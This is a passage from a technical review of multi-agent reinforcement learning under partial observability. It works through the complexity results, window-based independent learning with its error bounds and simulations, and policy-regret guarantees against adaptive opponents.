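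Golowich and colleagues also proved that no algorithm could do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so the lower bound is no longer supported. Neither is their result that planning stays hard under a weaker condition, which only requires every two individual states to produce different observations. A polynomial-time method for observable problems may therefore exist, although the refutation does not provide one. The PSPACE and NEXP results do not depend on the hypothesis.

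*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) still cites the lower bound under that hypothesis and extends it to its own class of problems, so the extension is no longer supported either. The paper's algorithm does not rely on the hypothesis. It needs only a decoder that guesses the state correctly with at least some minimum probability in every state. If that probability is one half, the decoder has been right at least once in the last seven steps with probability 99%. The planner cannot tell when the decoder was right, so it keeps a probability for each of the recent steps and plans with those. This works even when old information fades slowly. In one of the paper's examples, forgetting a wrong belief takes a number of steps proportional to the number of states, so a planner that relied on a window of recent history would need a far longer window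 than is practical. The result covers one planner that knows the rules, not several learners.

### Sharing information

In Liu and Zhang's tractable games, what players know is divided into common information, which everybody has, and private information. In one arrangement, all players learn everybody's observations and actions one step late, so each player's only private information is its latest observation. The technician in the earlier example would then know whether the colleague had repaired the machine, instead of guessing from the colleague's habits. More generally, Liu and Zhang require that, given the common information, beliefs about the state and others' private information do not depend on the players' past policies.

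The players can then plan backwards from the last step. For each possible set of common information, the method computes an equilibrium in which each player chooses a rule for turning its private information into an action. Players who remember everything have too many cases to consider. With two players who each have two actions and two observations, there are at least 69 billion cases at step ten. Liu and Zhang therefore keep only the recent part of the common information. If the joint observations are also informative, the method finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in zero-sum and shared-reward games, and an approximate correlated equilibrium in others. The computing time and number of episodes are quasi-polynomial.

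However, the bound grows with the number of joint actions and joint observations. Ten players with two actions and two observations each have about a million combinations, and the bound raises this number to a large power. When players share a reward, finding the best joint policy is harder than finding an equilibrium. One step of the method is then NP-hard even for two players, unless the game has extra structure, such as only one player at a time affecting the state.

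### Hidden states that players control separately

Jordan and Kamgarpour avoid sharing by restricting the game. Each player has its own hidden state, which responds only to that player's actions, and its own noisy observations of that state. A player's belief about its state therefore does not depend on the other players' policies. Other players affect it only through the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 at each step and may depend on everyone's states and actions.

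The rewards must come from a potential at every step, meaning that if one player's state and action change while everyone else's stay the same, its reward and the potential change by equal amounts. A game with visible states can satisfy such a condition in every state and still have no potential overall, as in the earlier example where two players' choices determined which of them received a reward. Here the condition guarantees an overall potential, because no player can affect another's state.

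The method also needs old information to matter less over time. Jordan and Kamgarpour therefore assume filter stability, which means that if two different beliefs about a player's state are updated with the same action and observation, the distance between them becomes at most 1 − ρ times what it was, for some ρ above 0. With ρ = 0.5, the distance at least halves at every step, whatever the player does and sees.

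Players can then use only their last m observations and the m − 1 actions between them. Two histories that agree on this window lead to beliefs that differ by at most (1 − ρ)^(m−1). Replacing the full history with the window therefore causes an error of at most 2(1 − ρ)^(m−1) in the expected reward at each step. It causes an error of the same size in the probabilities of the next observation, which can affect up to H later rewards in an episode of H steps. Together these cost at most 4H(1 − ρ)^(m−1) per step, and over the whole episode

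error ≤ 4H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1)

The table shows this bound for H = 50 and ρ = 0.5, with two actions and two observations.

| Window length m | Error bound (largest possible return: 50) | Possible windows per player |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.5 | 524,288 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 537 million |
| 18 | 0.076 | 34 billion |
| 19 | 0.038 | 137 billion |

A player needs a window of m = 18 to keep the error below 0.1. The error can enter an equilibrium twice, in the value of the player's policy and in the value of the player's best deviation. At m = 18, an exact equilibrium of the game played with windows is therefore guaranteed to be a 0.15-Nash equilibrium of the real game, and bringing this bound below 0.1 takes m = 19.

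### The algorithm

Every player runs the same algorithm, and all of them agree in advance on its settings. They exchange nothing while they learn.

1. The player starts by choosing all its actions with equal probability in every window.
2. It keeps its policy fixed for T episodes. At each step it takes a random action with probability ζ and otherwise follows its policy. It records its own observations, actions and rewards.
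3. From this record it estimates what follows each combination of window and action. If it transmitted 200 times in a certain window and then observed an empty queue 150 times, it estimates that probability at 0.75. It also averages the rewards for each combination. Combinations that never came up get an estimate of 0.
4. Working backwards from the last step, it computes a value for each combination, which is the average reward plus the expected value of the next window under its current policy.
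5. In each window, it moves a fraction η of its probability to the action with the highest value. If two actions are equally likely and η = 0.1, the better one rises to 0.55.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 K times, with η shrinking as one over the square root of the number of repetitions so far.

The fifth step is gradual to avoid overshooting, which happened in the bridge game when drivers all reacted strongly to the same congestion. Jordan and Kamgarpour adapted the method from one for games with visible states.

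### How the others' errors reach a player's estimates

A player's average rewards depend on how the other players behaved. Jordan and Kamgarpour identify two errors that this causes in the averages, and running more episodes corrects neither.

While a player collects its data, the other players are exploring too. Suppose the other device in the radio game has a policy that transmits 30% of the time, but it acts at random 10% of the time. It will then transmit 32% of the time, so the first device will estimate the value of transmitting as 0.36 instead of 0.4. When players have states, the random moves also change which states the others are in later. For N players, the resulting error in a reward estimate is at most 4NHζ. With two players and 50 steps, ζ has to be below 0.00025 to keep this bound under 0.1.

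The other error comes from the window approximation. The proof that the players climb a common function concerns an imaginary game in which the window determines the probabilities of what comes next. But the player's rewards come from the real game, in which the others' states depend on their whole histories. Each of the other players departs from the imaginary game a little at every step, which adds an error of order N²H(1 − ρ)^(m−1) to the proof. With two players and m = 18, this error is only about 0.0015.

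### What the theorem guarantees

Besides separate states, a potential and filter stability, the theorem makes two assumptions. Every observation must have at least some probability β > 0 in every state, so that each window has a chance of coming up. Players can ensure this by adding random noise to their own observations. The players' policies must also visit often enough the windows that a best response would visit. A coefficient κ measures any shortfall, as the distribution mismatch coefficient does for visible states. κ only has to be bounded on average over the K repetitions, but the players cannot check this beforehand because κ depends on the policies that come up during learning. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave open which games keep κ small.

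Under these assumptions, with high probability, at least one of the K joint policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the real game (a best-iterate guarantee), even when a player can deviate to a policy that uses its entire history of observations and actions. If κ is moderate, the number of episodes and the computing time are quasi-polynomial and do not grow exponentially with the number of players.

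The bound on T is still enormous. With two actions, ε = ζ = 0.1 and β = 0.25, a particular window of length 18 may occur only once in about 10³⁴ episodes. The bound grows as the square of that figure, so it exceeds 10⁶⁸ episodes per repetition.

The theorem also sets the exploration rate ζ equal to ε, which does not seem to fit the rest of the proof. The proof requires errors in the value estimates to be below about ε/(κNH), but with ζ = ε, the bound on the error from exploration alone is 4NHε for each reward. A much smaller ζ would fix this, and the number of episodes would increase further but remain quasi-polynomial.

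The policies in the theorem also do not use the information in rewards. In the paper's transmission game, sending earns a player 0.65, 0.35, 0.30 or 0, depending on whether it had a packet and whether the other player also sent. A player that remembered its rewards would know after each transmission whether its queue had been empty. The guarantee does not cover deviations that use this information.

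### Two simulations

In the transmission game, two players share a channel for six steps, and each has a queue that is empty or holds one packet. A sensor reports the queue correctly 55% of the time. Jordan and Kamgarpour ran the algorithm with 100,000 episodes per repetition and calculated exactly how much either player could gain by deviating. This gain fell by a factor of 10 to 100 within about 20 repetitions and then levelled off. The final level was lower with longer windows, up to a window of five, which already covered everything the players could usefully remember.

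The theory does not explain how well this worked. Information fades slowly in this game, with ρ only about 0.004, so the error bound at m = 5 is about 142, even though no player can earn more than 6. A more accurate sensor, right 60% of the time, would violate the filter stability assumption, because a single reading could push two beliefs further apart than the queue's randomness brings them together. Filter stability in this strict form is therefore easier to satisfy with uninformative sensors, which conflicts with the need for informative ones to ensure observability.

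In the second simulation, two players cross a 3×3 grid with two walls to reach a common goal. They pay a penalty whenever they share a cell, and the only route passes through the centre. Filter stability fails here because a player that is sure it has reached the goal remains sure forever. The players' total return stayed around −19 with a window of one observation, but reached about 5.15 with a window of two and 5.32 with a window of three. Memory therefore helped, but these results don't show whether the players were near an equilibrium, because checking that would have meant searching about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ histories.

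### Learning card games from one's own hands

Jordan and Kamgarpour describe their work as, to the best of their knowledge, the first on provable independent learning in partially observable Markov games, which is too broad as worded. Kozuno, Munos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games...*, had already given a method in which each player updates its policy from its own observations, actions and rewards. Their results apply to games like poker, where two players have opposed interests and neither forgets what it has seen or done. These games also have a tree structure, meaning that only one sequence of events can lead to any given state.

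The tree structure makes the problem manageable. The probability of reaching a given decision and taking a given action is a product of three factors: the player's own action probabilities along the way, the opponent's, and those of chance events such as the deal. Only the first factor depends on the player's policy, so the player's expected return is linear in that factor. As with the score-function estimator, the player does not need to know the other two factors.

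After each episode, the player estimates a loss for each action it took:

estimate = (1 − reward) / (own probability of getting there and taking the action + γ)

Here γ is a small constant. Suppose the player bets with probability 0.5 and later, after its opponent raises, calls with probability 0.2. If calling brings a reward of 0.3, the estimate for the call is (1 − 0.3)/(0.5 × 0.2) = 7 without γ and about 6.4 with γ = 0.01. Adding γ makes the estimates slightly too low on average, but it limits how large they can get when the player does something unlikely.

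The player then updates its policy from the last decision back to the first. At each decision, it lowers the probability of the action it took by an exponential factor that reflects the loss there and the losses that followed. It updates only the decisions that came up in that episode, so the update takes little computation and the player does not need a list of all possible situations beforehand.

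If both players do this for T episodes, the exploitability gap of their average policies is, with high probability, of order

(X√A + Y√B) / √T

where X and Y are the numbers of situations in which the two players may have to decide, and A and B are their numbers of actions. With 1,000 situations and two actions each, a gap of 0.1 takes about 800 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Averaging policies fails in general Markov games, but it works here if the player weights each past policy by how likely its own choices were to lead to the situation in question. The player can compute these weights alone. A player's regret bound also holds when an adversary chooses the opponent's policy, and even the game itself, afresh in every episode.

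*Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) continues this line of work with the same kind of game, and the log-barrier method that Fiegel and colleagues proposed for matrix games also extends to games with hidden information. Jordan and Kamgarpour add a guarantee for potential games with any number of players, whose policies need to remember only a window of recent history. In a game tree, the number of situations a player can face can grow exponentially with the length of the game, reaching about 10³⁰ with 50 steps, two actions and two observations.

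### Opponents that react to the player

Ordinary regret is misleading when an opponent adapts. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and cooperating alone pays 0, and that the opponent copies the player's previous move. A player who always defects earns 1 per round and has no ordinary regret, because cooperating against the same defections would have earned 0. But if the player had always cooperated, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the player would have earned 3. Policy regret uses this second comparison, so here it is about 2 per round. It accounts for the player's influence on others, as the peer-learning term does in a gradient.

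*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) shows how a player can keep policy regret low when the state is hidden and it sees only its own observations and actions. The opponent may react to the player's last m policies, where m is now the length of the opponent's memory, but its way of reacting must be smooth and stay the same. For example, the opponent may cooperate as often as the player did, but it may not stop cooperating as soon as the player's cooperation rate drops below 50%. The player's observations must also reveal any difference between the possible rules of the game within a fixed number of steps.

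The player keeps a set of models, each describing both the game and the opponent's reactions, that fit all its data so far. It picks the model with the highest achievable return and plays the best policy for that model over many episodes, so that the opponent's reaction has time to settle. It stops as soon as the data contradict the model, or when it reaches a limit that doubles from one stage to the next. Policy regret after T episodes is of order √T, with factors for the complexity of the models and the length of an episode, plus a term of order mH·log T for the time the opponent takes to adjust. With m = 5, H = 10 and a million episodes, the adjustment term is about 700, while H√T is 10,000. No algorithm can improve on √T, even when the state is fully visible and the opponent never reacts.

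Arora's bound is measured in episodes, not computing time, and it applies to one player whose opponent reacts in a fixed way to that player's last m policies. If the opponent used the same algorithm, its policy would depend on all its past data, and the guarantee would no longer apply.
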